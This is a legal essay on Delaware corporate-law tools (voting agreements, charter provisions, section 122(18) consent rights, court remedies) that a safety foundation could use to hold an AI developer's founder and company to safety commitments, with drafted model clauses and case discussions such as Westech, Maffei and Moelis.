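A founder who blocked every new share could leave the company unable to pay for computing, including the computing it uses for safety tests. The company could issue non-voting stock instead, because Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* allows a charter to create classes with full, limited or no voting powers. If the 500 million new shares carried no votes, the founder would keep 59.9% of the vote. Investors might pay less for those shares, which gives the founder and the company a reason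 to resist the clause.

A separate class of shares for the foundation would also avoid the problem, because neither a sale nor a new issue would affect its three seats.

### When another company buys the developer

A merger can end a voting agreement in a day. Typically the buyer's subsidiary merges with the developer, and the developer's old shares turn into cash or stock in the buyer, so the founder no longer has any votes in the developer.

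If the founder receives stock, the agreement can cover the new shares by using words like those in Pike's proxy, which extended to securities issued "in respect" of the original ones. But the founder's votes will usually matter much less in a larger company. Suppose a buyer with 9 billion one-vote shares issues another billion to acquire the developer, one for each old share. The founder's share of the votes would fall from 59.9% at the developer to 1.3% at the buyer.

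SpaceX's takeover of xAI was unusual because Elon Musk controlled both companies. If he had signed a voting agreement limited to xAI stock, it would have had little effect after the takeover. If the agreement had also covered replacement shares, it would have applied to any SpaceX stock he received in exchange, but not to the SpaceX stock he already owned. To bind his voting majority in SpaceX, it would have had to cover his votes in any company that controls the developer.

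The buyer's obligations depend on who made each promise. In a merger, the developer's own contracts normally pass to the surviving company, so a contractual promise of outside testing could continue. The founder's voting agreement is a contract between shareholders, so it doesn't bind a buyer who hasn't signed it. The charter offers little protection, since the buyer usually becomes the only shareholder and can rewrite it. A buyer who takes only the models, staff and computers can generally choose which contracts to accept.

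The foundation therefore has to use the founder's votes before the merger closes. A founder with 59.9% of the votes who has promised to vote against an unsuitable merger can stop it. A buyer who wants the company must then sign the safety mandate, which gives the foundation a contract with the new owner. Unilever made promises about Ben & Jerry's social mission when it bought that company in 2000.

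A founder might instead promise to elect safety directors "until a change of control". This wording makes a sale easier because the buyer doesn't inherit old commitments. But it protects the mandate only until closing, when control of the models passes to somebody who has promised nothing. The founder could even vote for the merger without breaking the promise.

With 42.9% of the votes, the founder could oppose a merger as promised and still lose, but only if holders of more than 87.6% of the other votes supported the deal. A buyer can also avoid a merger vote by offering to buy shares directly from their owners, so the founder also has to promise not to sell in such an offer.

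> 13. The Founder will vote against any merger or sale of the business, and will not sell Shares to the buyer, unless the buyer and its ultimate parent have signed the Mandate and promised to require the same of any later buyer. This Agreement covers all shares the Founder receives in exchange, and the Founder's votes in any company that controls the business.

### Moving the company to another state

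A company can change its state of incorporation without changing its owners, offices or products. In Delaware, the board proposes the move and a majority of the outstanding votes must approve it. The voting agreement remains a contract, but a different state's law may now govern how long it lasts and what it can cover. For example, a thirty-year agreement valid in Delaware would last only fifteen years in Nevada.

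The parties can choose Delaware law in their agreement, but this may not be enough. Seitz applied Delaware law in the Ringling case because the votes were in a Delaware company, so if the company moved to Nevada, the same reasoning would favour Nevada law.

The leading case on such moves is *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025). Gregory Maffei controlled the travel company Tripadvisor and its parent through high-vote shares. In 2023 their boards decided to convert both companies from Delaware to Nevada corporations. The proposal would have failed without Maffei's votes, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Corporate Conversion Out of Delaware Under Blue Skies* (2025). Morris James' *Chancery Upholds Challenge to TripAdvisor's Conversion From a Delaware Corporation* (2024) notes that the board did not make the move conditional on approval by a special committee or a majority of the minority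 shareholders.

Shareholders sued, alleging that Maffei and the directors wanted Nevada's stronger protection from lawsuits. In February 2024, the Court of Chancery let most of the case go ahead but refused to consider blocking the move. It applied "entire fairness", a demanding test that requires the defendants to prove they treated the other shareholders fairly.

Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously reversed a year later. It applied the business judgment rule, under which courts generally defer to directors who act in good faith and without a conflict of interest. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Chancery Court* (2025) explains that nobody had alleged the move would defeat an existing or threatened claim, and that the record indicated the board had acted on a "clear day". The court considered protection from lawsuits that might never happen too speculative to count as a special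 benefit for Maffei.

A founder who dislikes a safety mandate can therefore move the company out of Delaware with little risk from the state's fairness rules if no dispute has begun. That may change once a dispute begins. National Law Review's *Delaware Supreme Court Holds Business Judgment Governs Decision to Reincorporate* notes that the deferential rule assumes the company is not trying to avoid existing or threatened litigation and has no specific transaction planned. If the foundation suspects a breach, it should put its claim in writing before the board votes to leave. It would still have to persuade a court that a contract claim against the founder is the kind of litigation the judges meant.

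A contract protects the foundation better. Maffei's votes decided the Tripadvisor move, so a binding promise from him to vote against it would have stopped it, whatever standard the court applied to the directors.

AI developers have real alternatives to Delaware. EIN Presswire's *Is “DExit” real?* lists SpaceX and Tesla among the companies that have left. In June 2026, shareholders of the computer maker Dell approved a move to Texas with 97% of the vote (Revell, 2026, *Dell shareholders approve legal move from Delaware to Texas*). Shareholders approved 21 moves at meetings in 2025 and seven more by written consent, according to *Is It Time To DExit?* by the law firm Akin. Nevada was the more popular destination that year, but by mid-April 2026 Texas had already passed its own 2025 total. Still, new incorporations in Delaware grew in the six months after *Maffei*, according to ArentFox Schiff's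 *The ‘DExit’ That Never Happened*.

A move can also change where shareholders have to sue. A&O Shearman's *Beyond DExit* (2026) describes a Delaware ruling that dismissed three lawsuits brought on Tesla's behalf because the company had adopted a bylaw sending such cases to Texas, even though the shareholders had sued before the bylaw existed. A foundation suing a founder for breach of contract is in a different position, but its agreement should name a court so that the founder has less basis for using a later bylaw to dispute where the case is heard.

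> 14. The Founder will vote, at a meeting or by written consent, against moving the Company to another state unless the Foundation agrees in writing. The Delaware Court of Chancery, or another Delaware court if Chancery has no jurisdiction, will hear disputes under this Agreement no matter where the Company is incorporated.

The foundation might reasonably agree to a move to Texas, which sets no maximum term for voting agreements. In return, it could ask the founder to sign a new agreement under Texas law before the company leaves Delaware.

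## Who can enforce a voting commitment, and what courts refuse to enforce

Delaware courts will enforce a founder's promise about how to vote shares, but generally not a promise about how to act as a director. The public normally has no right to sue to enforce the agreement. A developer can also release a model long before a court decides whether the founder broke the agreement.

### One breach from start to finish

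Suppose the example company's three safety directors are holding up the release of a model that no outsider has tested. On Monday, March 1, 2027, the founder signs a written consent removing all three. If the charter permits written consents, section 228 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires no advance notice, so the founder's signature is enough. The other six directors fill the empty seats that afternoon and approve the release for the following week. The foundation finds out when it receives the notice the company must promptly send to shareholders who did not sign.

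The founder's lawyers would point out that clause 1(a) of the model agreement obliges the founder to vote for the foundation's nominees but does not expressly forbid removing them afterward.

A similar gap led to years of trouble at Westech Capital, a Texas financial company. Its founder, John Gorman, held nearly 54% of the votes but had signed a voting agreement with new investors in 2011 (Valihura, 2014, *Salamone v. Gorman*). The agreement reserved two of the seven board seats for directors elected by a listed group of "Key Holders". In August 2013, Gorman tried to use his own shares to remove one of these directors, Robert Halder. The Court of Chancery accepted the removal because it read another clause as letting whoever held a majority of the Key Holders' shares remove these directors. The Supreme Court reversed. The Key Holders elected the two directors with one vote each, regardless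 of how many shares they held, and the court read the agreement as requiring the same method for removal.

The foundation should not have to rely on a judge to find that symmetry.

> 15. The Founder will not vote, or sign a consent, to remove a Safety Director unless the Foundation asks in writing. The Founder will give the Foundation 20 business days' notice before signing any written consent.

With clause 15 in place, the foundation can sue on Tuesday. Section 225 lets any shareholder or director ask the Court of Chancery to decide whether a removal was valid and who holds the disputed seats. If the founder's 60 million votes are disregarded, as Mrs. Haley's were in Ringling, there are no valid votes for the removal. The three safety directors therefore remain in office, and the board had no vacancies to fill.

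After a breach at an annual election, the foundation should ask for specific performance, an order to vote as promised. Pearson did not give Mrs. Ringling such an order, but he wrote only that other relief did not seem appropriate "in this proceeding". Under section 227, the court can have its own magistrate run a new election and can punish a disobedient officer or director for contempt. The statutory penalty for a disobedient company is at most $5,000, too little to deter an AI developer.

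Disregarding votes worked better at Westech than it would in the example company's annual election. Gorman's candidates won the September 2013 election by 5,969,288 votes to 3,375,000, but Mike Dura, a director he had tried to replace, kept his seat. Almost all of Westech's shareholders had signed the agreement, so there was no large group of outside investors to elect other candidates. The foundation would therefore have a stronger remedy if it persuaded the largest investors to sign too.

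### How long a judgment takes

Gorman and his opponents both sued on August 27, 2013. The Court of Chancery ruled about nine months later, on May 29, 2014, and the Supreme Court ruled on December 9, 2014, more than fifteen months after the case began. The case was an expedited summary proceeding, and the judge decided it on written evidence.

Courts can move faster. In a 2010 fight over the board of EMAK Worldwide, a marketing company, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled 71 days after the Court of Chancery did, according to the dates in Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Kurz v. Holbrook (In Part)* (2010). Claims for money usually take much longer. Minority shareholders of Sears Hometown, a retailer, won damages in January 2024 for events in 2019.

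Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. If a court took as long to give its first ruling as it did in Westech, a developer working at that pace could release three more models before the ruling. The developer could withdraw a model that it ran on its own computers, but if it had published the model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run a copy), no court could recall them.

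The foundation therefore needs an order within days. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order that quickly if the claim looks plausible and waiting would cause harm that money cannot repair. In disputes over who the directors are, the Court of Chancery commonly orders a company to keep to its ordinary business until the case ends. A developer would argue that releasing models is its ordinary business, so the foundation should ask the judge to name the disputed release in the order.

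The notice period in clause 15 gives the foundation four weeks to go to court before the founder acts. If the founder ignores the notice period, the foundation can easily prove a breach, even if the parties disagree about the model.

### Why damages do little

Damages compensate the person who sues for a financial loss, and the foundation would have almost no financial loss. In the Sears Hometown case, the court awarded $1.78 a share, or about $18.3 million for all the minority shareholders. A foundation with one share would have received $1.78 plus interest. The people a dangerous model might hurt would not be parties to the foundation's suit.

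The agreement could set the damages for a breach in advance, but courts refuse to enforce a sum that is far out of proportion to any loss the parties could have expected. A founder worth tens of billions might also choose to pay a smaller sum and break the commitment. The agreement should instead state that money would be an inadequate remedy and that a court may order performance. Delaware judges usually give weight to such a clause, though they can still decide whether an order is appropriate.

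### Who may sue

Either signatory can sue for breach of the voting agreement. A voting trustee, as the registered shareholder, can also use section 225.

An investor who did not sign the agreement has a weaker position. Section 225 would let the investor challenge the March removal, or the result of a vote on a charter amendment. But the court in Ringling rejected Mrs. Haley's votes at the request of "the injured party", by which it meant the other signatory. The founder would reply that the agreement gave the investor no rights.

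A safety organisation without shares cannot bring a section 225 case, but it may be able to sue as a third-party beneficiary, someone the signatories meant the contract to benefit. Delaware courts ask whether the signatories intended the benefit as a gift or to meet an existing obligation, and whether benefiting the organisation was a material part of their purpose. The agreement should name the organisation and state that it can enforce the founder's promises.

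Naming "the public" as a beneficiary of the founder's promise would probably not make it enforceable by the public, because a court would likely see people in general as incidental beneficiaries, who gain from a contract without acquiring rights under it. Benefit-corporation law gives certain shareholders a separate right to sue, and a state attorney general may be able to act where a charity holds control, but neither lets an ordinary citizen enforce the promise.

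### When the signatories agree to cancel

The founder and the foundation can cancel their agreement together, just as the Ringling agreement expressly allowed its two parties to end it in writing. If the founder offered the foundation a $200 million grant to cancel the safety mandate, nobody else would have a contractual right to object.

A clause requiring an outsider's consent is not enough unless the outsider has rights of its own, because the two signatories could otherwise cancel that clause as well. Signatories can normally change a third-party beneficiary's rights until the beneficiary has relied on them, sued, or accepted them at a signatory's request. A named organisation should therefore accept its rights in writing on the day the others sign, or preferably sign as a full party.

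Even then, the founder may be able to buy the outsider out. The Westech agreement gave one investor, James Pallotta, the right to choose a director while he or his affiliates owned enough stock, as a limit on the founder's control. In August 2013 the founder, Gorman, arranged to buy Pallotta's shares, obtained his proxy and took the seat himself. The Court of Chancery recognised Gorman as the director for that seat.

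> 16. No amendment, waiver, settlement or cancellation takes effect until the Monitor has signed it. The Monitor is a party to this Agreement and may enforce it alone. The Monitor's rights do not depend on owning shares, and the Monitor may not transfer those rights to the Founder or to anyone the Founder controls or pays.

The monitor could be a university or another safety organisation. It should not depend on the same donors as the foundation, because a shared donor might influence both. Having several monitors would make collusion harder, but any one of them could block a sensible change. The parties can limit this problem by letting the reviewer in clause 8 update the technical tests and requiring the monitor's signature only for changes to the promises.

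A waiting period would help too. If cancellation took effect 180 days after a public announcement, employees, customers and regulators would have time to respond. They could not stop the cancellation in court, but a founder who cares about the company's reputation might abandon it.

Clause 16 cannot prevent all three parties from agreeing to cancel. To prevent that, the mandate would need a holder whose governing document forbids it to give up the right.

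### Promises as a shareholder and promises as a director

The classic case on promises about board decisions concerned the New York Giants baseball team. Charles Stoneham, who owned most of its parent company, sold some shares to the team's manager, John McGraw, and to Francis McQuade, a city magistrate. In May 1919 the three agreed to do their best to keep one another in office as directors and officers, at stated salaries. Stoneham and McGraw abstained when the board replaced McQuade as treasurer in 1928, and McQuade sued to enforce the agreement.

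In *McQuade v. Stoneham* (Pound, 1934), New York's highest court ruled against McQuade. It held that shareholders may combine to elect directors but may not contract in advance about whom those directors will appoint or what they will pay, because the directors also have duties to shareholders who did not sign. The court also held that the law barred McQuade, as a city magistrate, from taking a job at the company.

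One judge accepted only this second reason. In a separate opinion in the New York Court of Appeals' *McQuade v. Stoneham*, he noted that Stoneham could already choose the directors, who in turn chose the officers. The contract merely obliged Stoneham to share that power with two others. A founder could make the same argument about a safety mandate, but the argument is weaker if the company has other shareholders who never agreed to the mandate. When the New York court enforced a similar promise two years later, the company's only two shareholders had both signed it.

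Delaware courts draw much the same line. In 1956 the Court of Chancery refused to enforce the part of an agreement among American Independent Oil's shareholders that was meant to control how their directors voted. The state's Supreme Court later struck down the whole agreement. The legislature has since relaxed the rule for companies that elect "close corporation" status, but these can have no more than 30 shareholders and cannot offer stock to the public. In the 2024 Moelis case, the Court of Chancery applied similar reasoning to a contract that the company itself had signed, and the legislature then changed the law on such contracts.

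| What the founder promises | Role in which the founder acts | Would a Delaware court enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for the foundation's nominees | Shareholder | Yes |
| Vote against deleting "safely" from the charter | Shareholder | Yes |
| Vote for a bylaw that makes the board approve a risky release twice | Shareholder | Probably, if the bylaw leaves the decision to the board |
| Vote at board meetings against releasing an untested model | Director | Probably not |
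| Make the board dismiss a chief executive who breaches the mandate | Director | Probably not |

The bylaw in the table lets a shareholder use its vote to slow a release without dictating the decision. It has a precedent in *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (Laster, 2024), which was decided after a trial. Edward Lampert controlled Sears Hometown, a retailer, but did not sit on its board. In 2019 a committee of independent directors planned to liquidate the company's larger business, which Lampert believed would destroy value. He used his votes to adopt a bylaw that required 90% of the board to approve a liquidation at two meetings, at least 30 business days apart. He also removed two of the committee's members. Laster upheld both actions.

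A founder could promise to adopt a similar bylaw for any model that an evaluator considers dangerous. The six weeks between the two board votes would give the foundation time to go to court. If the bylaw required more than two thirds of the directors to approve the release, the three safety directors could block it by voting together.

A court might strike down such a bylaw. In 2008 the Delaware Supreme Court distinguished bylaws that set a procedure for the board from bylaws that dictate its decisions, and it rejected one that could have forced directors to act against their duties. A permanent veto over the company's main product also restricts the board far more than Lampert's bylaw did. A delay would be easier to defend, especially if the board could shorten it in an emergency, such as when the company needs to release a safer replacement quickly. The founder should also promise to restore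 the bylaw if the board repeals it.

### The founder's duties to other shareholders

An investor could sue the founder for complying with the agreement. Laster held that a controlling shareholder has duties to the company and its minority shareholders when voting, though limited ones, while an ordinary shareholder does not. The controller may always refuse to vote for a change, but when voting to change the status quo, the controller must not harm the company or the minority intentionally or through gross negligence.

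Most of the model agreement is safe under this rule. Clauses 1(b) and 1(c) require the founder to vote against amendments and mergers, which keeps things as they are. Clause 1(d) carries more risk because it requires the founder to remove directors who approved a breach. Laster applied "enhanced scrutiny" to a removal like that, which would require the founder to prove a legitimate aim and a reasonable way of pursuing it. An evaluator's finding that the company skipped a required test would be good evidence of both. Lampert had no detailed written analysis, but he won on this point because the judge believed his testimony about his reasons.

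The outcome could be less certain if the directors had approved a very profitable release and the test was obsolete. A court might hesitate to order a removal that seemed likely to hurt the company. The agreement could excuse the founder in that case, but only after a court had found that keeping the promise would breach the founder's duties. If the founder could decide the question alone, clause 1(d) would be nearly worthless.

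Investors have less legal leverage over the founder than they did in 2024. Delaware amended its law in 2025 so that controlling shareholders do not have to pay damages for carelessness alone, though they can still be liable for disloyalty or bad faith. According to Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Identifies Fiduciary Duties and Standard of Review*, Laster also left open whether courts should use a more lenient test when a controller acts on a "clear day", with no dispute under way. A founder who adopts the safety bylaw before any model is in dispute would be more likely to get that test.

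The same duties can help the foundation. Laster discusses *Hollinger v. Black*, in which Conrad Black, who controlled a newspaper company, promised in writing to support a sale process run by its board. He then pursued a different deal and adopted a bylaw that stopped the board from resisting. The Court of Chancery struck down the bylaw as a breach of his duties, because the written promise had defined the status quo and he had knowingly harmed the company by using his votes to change that status quo. If the AI developer signs the safety mandate, a founder who votes to undo it may wrong the company as well as the foundation. The company would then have its own claim, although a board loyal to the founder might not bring it.

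### Paying for a promise

The foundation may want to give the founder something valuable in return for the votes. Delaware courts once treated vote buying as illegal in itself, but the Court of Chancery relaxed that rule in *Schreiber v. Carney* (1982).

Texas International Airlines wanted to reorganise through a merger, but Jet Capital, which held 35% of its stock, could block it. Jet Capital objected because the merger would leave it with a large tax bill unless it first exercised some warrants, which it could not afford to do. The airline lent it about $3.3 million on favourable terms, and Jet Capital dropped its opposition. The court agreed that this was vote buying, since Jet Capital had received a personal benefit for giving up its free choice. But it held that such a deal is void only if it is meant to defraud or disenfranchise other shareholders, and that courts should otherwise examine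 whether it was fair. The airline's independent shareholders had approved the loan after full disclosure, so the court upheld it.

In the EMAK case, director Donald Kurz bought 150,000 shares from a stockholder named Boutros to win a contest for control. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Decides Case Regarding "Stockholders of Record"* explains that this was not improper vote buying because Kurz acquired the economic interest along with the votes. But the Delaware Supreme Court refused to count the shares because Boutros had signed an agreement that barred the transfer, which left Kurz's side without enough votes. The case supports clause 9 because it suggests that a buyer who takes the founder's shares in breach of a valid restriction may be unable to vote them.

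Unlike Kurz, the foundation would usually have influence over votes but almost no economic interest. Richards, Layton & Finger's *The Delaware Court of Chancery Redefines Record Holders Addresses Vote Buying Claims* notes that the lower court included this separation of votes from economic interest among the practices it might examine, and that the law on votes bought without company money was undeveloped. The promises exchanged in the model agreement should cause little difficulty. A $10 million loan that comes with a proxy would attract more attention, and a cash payment to the founder would attract even more.

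Even then, the foundation would have a reasonable defence, because it would be trying to hold the company to a public safety commitment and the investors could not have outvoted the founder anyway. The foundation should still publish the terms and, if it pays anything substantial, ask the independent shareholders to approve them.

### Disclosure as a group

Delaware lets a voting agreement stay private, but federal law usually requires its disclosure if the company's stock is publicly traded. Under section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act, shareholders who agree to act together in voting their stock count as a group. If the group owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares, it must generally file a Schedule 13D within five business days. The filing describes the group's plans and attaches any written agreement about the shares.

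A foundation with one share would join a group that owns 60% of the company, so it would need securities lawyers and accurate records. Founders who held their stock before the company listed can often use a shorter form, but it may not remain available after they sign an agreement meant to influence control.

Disclosure also makes it harder to cancel the agreement quietly. The group must amend its filing within two business days of a material change, so other shareholders and the press would soon learn if the parties had weakened the mandate. Section 13(d) would apply to an agreement covering a listed class of voting stock at Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX or Anthropic. Shareholders of a private developer have no such duty, so the foundation should write an equivalent one into the contract.

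### Bankruptcy

If the founder goes bankrupt, the official who takes over the founder's property can ask the court for permission to abandon contracts that both sides still have to perform. If the voting agreement were abandoned, the foundation would probably be left with a claim for damages worth very little. Creditors could also press for the shares to be sold free of the agreement. A voting trust should be more secure because the trustee already legally owns the shares, and the founder's creditors can normally take only what the founder still has.

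If the developer goes bankrupt, most lawsuits against it stop automatically. When Sears Hometown filed for bankruptcy in December 2022, the filing halted one shareholder's request for the court to value its stock, but the case against Lampert went ahead. A suit against an AI founder could also continue, but the votes may soon be worthless. Reorganisation plans often cancel the old shares, and the bankruptcy court can approve a sale of the models to a buyer who never signed the mandate.

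### Can a court judge whether a model is safe?

A sceptic could still object that judges cannot enforce a word like "safe", because they have no expertise in testing AI models and experts disagree about which results matter. If a contract is too vague for a judge to tell whether someone has broken it, the judge may refuse to enforce it.

The Westech case shows that this problem also arises outside safety agreements. The two sides spent more than a year litigating whether "the majority of the holders" meant most of the people or most of the shares. They had adapted a standard form from a venture capital association's website and left almost no record of what they intended. The courts still settled the meaning, but they started from Delaware's preference for counting shares. If the foundation wants rights out of proportion to its single share, the agreement has to grant them explicitly.

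Naming an arbitrator answers much of the objection, because the judge then has to decide only whether the arbitrator made a decision, had the authority to make it and acted honestly, not whether a model is safe. In Ringling, nobody challenged Loos's good faith on appeal, and the court treated his instruction as binding without asking whether Dunn would make a good director. Requiring the arbitrator to rule within ten days would also shorten the court case, because the foundation could go to court with the main question already decided.

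The parties need to specify whether the person they appoint to decide disputes is an arbitrator or an expert. Delaware courts distinguish an arbitrator, who can settle a whole dispute including its legal questions, from an expert, who decides a defined factual question. If the agreement appoints an "auditor" without saying which is meant, the founder can start a separate dispute over how much the auditor was entitled to decide. Even an arbitrator cannot make a promise enforceable if the law forbids it, such as a promise about the founder's vote at a board meeting.

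An auditor also needs evidence, and the company has most of it. The voting agreement does not oblige the company to hand over its test results unless the company has also signed a contract.

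## Contracts in which the company itself accepts limits

A developer can promise a shareholder that it will not take certain actions, such as releasing a model or dismissing the head of safety, without that shareholder's consent. Unlike a voting agreement, this contract binds the company itself, so it still holds if the founder sells shares and loses the majority. It can also cover decisions that shareholders never vote on and give an auditor the evidence it needs.

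In February 2024, Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down most of a well-known contract of this kind. Less than five months later, the legislature authorised such contracts in section 122(18) of the state's corporation law.

### Ken Moelis's eighteen approval rights

Ken Moelis founded the investment bank Moelis & Company in 2007 and listed it on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2014. The day before trading began, the company signed a contract with him and three entities he controlled. It required the board to get his written approval before taking eighteen kinds of action, including borrowing more than $20 million, appointing or removing senior officers, adopting the annual budget, amending the charter, agreeing to a merger and renaming the company. The board also had to recommend his candidates for a majority of its seats.

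When the company listed its shares, Moelis controlled 96.8% of the votes, so the contract gave him little he did not already have. He then sold stock, and by the time of the ruling he had 40.4% of the votes and about 6.5% of the equity. He kept the approval rights because they depended on conditions other than his share of the votes, such as a minimum shareholding of about 5% and his continued work for the company. The board had no right to end the contract.

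A pension fund sued in March 2023, arguing that the contract violated section 141(a), the general rule that the board manages the company. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Laster (2024) applied a two-step test and mostly agreed.

Laster first had to decide whether the contract was an ordinary commercial deal or part of the company's internal governance. The company argued that nobody could draw this line, since exclusive supply contracts also constrain boards and lenders often restrict dividends. Laster thought the line was easy to draw in this case. The only parties were the company, its founder and his entities. The contract was not tied to any loan or sale, and most of its terms restricted the board directly.

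The second step applied only to governance arrangements. Laster took it from the 1956 Chancery ruling on American Independent Oil and asked whether the restrictions removed "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own judgment. He found that the eighteen approval rights together did. The company argued that Moelis could only block decisions, not make them, but Laster thought someone who can block nearly everything a board does is effectively in charge. He upheld Moelis's right to propose directors and the company's promise to nominate them.

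Laster did not decide whether a shorter list would have been valid. A safety foundation whose only consent right covered model releases could have argued that the board remained free to run everything else. Investors would have answered that releasing models is an AI developer's main business.

He also pointed out that Moelis could have obtained most of these rights through the charter, which already let the board create preferred stock. The board could have issued him a single veto share carrying them.

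### The appeal and the rulings that followed

Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the decision in January 2026 without deciding whether the contract had violated section 141(a). *Moelis & Company v. West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund* (Traynor, 2026) relied on the difference between a void contract, which never has legal effect, and a voidable one, which has effect until someone successfully challenges it. The contract was at most voidable because the company could lawfully have put the same rights in its charter.

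That made the fund's delay decisive. Under the doctrine of laches, a court can reject a claim from someone who waited unreasonably long to bring it, and the usual benchmark here was three years. The fund had waited almost nine, although the 2014 prospectus had disclosed the approval rights. The fund lost the case, which cost its lawyers a $6 million fee award.

Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026) predicts that the ruling will make it harder for shareholders to attack a contract's terms as invalid on their face. In May 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed a similar challenge to the founders' rights at BRP Group, also as time-barred. A foundation that obtains a consent right should therefore publish the contract at once, because investors who know about it and wait three years will probably be too late to argue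 that it was invalid from the start. They could still object to how the foundation uses the right.

Laster (2026), in *Mickey Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, applied the Supreme Court's approach in June when he approved a settlement over founders' approval rights at the company. These lawsuits all began before August 2024, so the new statute did not govern them.

### What section 122(18) allows

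Legislators introduced the bill on May 23, 2024, three months after Laster's ruling, and it took effect on August 1. According to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*, it also covers older contracts, except those already in litigation by August 1. The state's 2026 amendments did not change section 122(18), as Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) shows.

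The Delaware Code requires the company's counterparty to be a current or prospective shareholder, or a beneficial owner of stock, and to sign in that capacity. The section sets no minimum holding. A foundation could sign first and receive its share afterward. A safety organisation with no stock and no plan to acquire any could not use the section, and would have to argue that its contract was a commercial one.

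The company must receive something in return, but the board decides the minimum. Getting the shareholder to take or refrain from some action can be enough. For example, the foundation might promise to pay for outside testing or to keep its share for ten years. The board should record in its minutes that it considered the promise enough.

The section lists three kinds of promise, without ruling out others:

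- The company may restrict or forbid its own actions, for example by agreeing never to publish a model's weights.
- It may make an action depend on the consent of "1 or more persons or bodies". These need not be shareholders, so the company could promise the foundation that it will not release a model without an outside evaluator's approval.
- It may promise that particular people or bodies will act in a certain way. The company could promise that its board will meet within five days of a bad test result.

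A company that breaks such a contract faces the ordinary remedies of contract law.

The section also makes a term unenforceable against the company if it conflicts with the charter or would be illegal in the charter itself. Laster's 2024 opinion lists terms that Delaware courts have rejected even in charters, such as giving directors permanent tenure or letting only large shareholders inspect the company's records. A foundation therefore could not use a contract to give a trusted scientist a board seat for life.

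The company cannot avoid a promise merely because the statute or charter gives the board power over the matter. Otherwise, section 141(a) would defeat almost every contract that section 122(18) is meant to allow.

Directors' duties separately limit these contracts. The section overrides section 141(a) but does not mention the duties of loyalty and care. According to the bill's official synopsis, directors still owe those duties when they decide whether to sign, perform or break such a contract.

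### A consent right over dangerous releases

Suppose the foundation in the example, with its single share, asks the developer to sign these terms:

> 17. The Company will not release a Covered Model, or let any company it controls do so, without the Foundation's written consent. Publishing the weights and giving customers access are both releases.
>
> 18. A Covered Model is one that the Evaluator rates above the Risk Level in Schedule B, or that the Company has not let the Evaluator test. The Company will send the Foundation every report by the Evaluator.
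>
> 19. The Foundation will decide whether to consent within 15 business days of receiving the report. It may refuse only because of a risk listed in Schedule B.
>
> 20. The Company will not amend its charter in a way that conflicts with these clauses unless the Foundation consents. The Foundation keeps these rights even if the Company takes away the Foundation's share.

Clauses 17 to 19 would very probably be valid because the foundation is a shareholder, the section expressly allows consent rights, and a charter could contain the same restriction. The parties could extend clause 17 to cover starting a training run or using a model inside the company.

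Clause 18 treats an untested model as dangerous because the company could otherwise keep a model classified as below the risk level by leaving it untested. For the same reason, the evaluator, not the company, decides whether a model is above the level.

A court could still review the board's decision to sign. If the directors were independent and well informed, the court would normally defer to them. A public benefit corporation's purpose gives its directors another reason to accept such a limit. The court would be more suspicious if the founder controlled both the board and the foundation, since the consent right might then be a way for the founder to keep power after selling most of the stock.

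It could also review a refusal. If the foundation withheld consent because it wanted a donation, it would break clause 19. Even without that clause, the duty of good faith that Delaware law reads into contracts would probably forbid this.

The hardest case is an honest refusal that the directors believe will badly harm the company. Suppose the evaluator rates a new model above the risk level because it is very good at finding security flaws, and the company wants to give it to hospitals that are under attack from hackers. An investor could argue that enforcing the contract here would make the directors breach their duties. The foundation would answer that the board accepted this risk when it signed. Section 122(18) favours the foundation, but the statute does not settle the point.

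### How the board could end the consent right

The simplest way is to get the foundation's agreement, so the company contract needs the same independent monitor as the one in clause 16 of the voting agreement. An end date also works, but the board could then wait for the contract to expire before a dangerous release.

The board may ask for an exception that lets it act without consent when its duties require this. Under the exception in the Goosehead settlement, the directors can go ahead if they "reasonably determine" that this is necessary to comply with their fiduciary duties, but they must normally give the founders notice and a hearing first. The founders can then challenge that judgment in court. This exception is risky for a safety foundation because the board could release the model before a judge ruled. If the foundation has to accept the exception, it should require at least 30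 days' notice and the evaluator's agreement that there is an emergency.

A founder with 60% of the votes and a friendly board could try to defeat the contract by amending the charter. An amendment that only confirmed the board's power over releases would not work, because under section 122(18) such provisions do not override the contract. But an amendment that barred the company from letting outsiders block a release might make clause 17 unenforceable.

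Clause 20 is meant to prevent this. The founder should also promise to vote against such an amendment, since clause 1(b) of the voting agreement covers only changes to the public-benefit purpose.

The company could also try to eliminate the foundation's share through a reverse split, for example by combining every thousand shares into one and paying cash for the fractions. The foundation was a shareholder when it signed, which is probably all the section requires, and the last sentence of clause 20 removes most of the remaining doubt.

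Finally, the board could break the contract and release the model. To prevent this, the foundation would need a court order before the release, as with a breach of the voting agreement.

### The dispute over the amendment

Supporters of section 122(18) mainly value certainty, because an investor who pays for a consent right does not want to learn ten years later that it was never valid. By 2024 many companies had signed similar contracts with founders and large investors, and Laster himself described the practice as regular. Akin Gump's *Delaware Chancery’s Moelis II Decision Provides Cautionary Tale for Boards and Activists* warned that his ruling would probably also encourage challenges to companies' settlements with activist investors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) credits the amendment with resolving the uncertainty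 about whether such contracts are valid.

It did not resolve all of it. Before the Supreme Court's decision, Bloomberg Law reported that corporate lawyers were still waiting to see how judges would interpret a "swiftly drafted" law.

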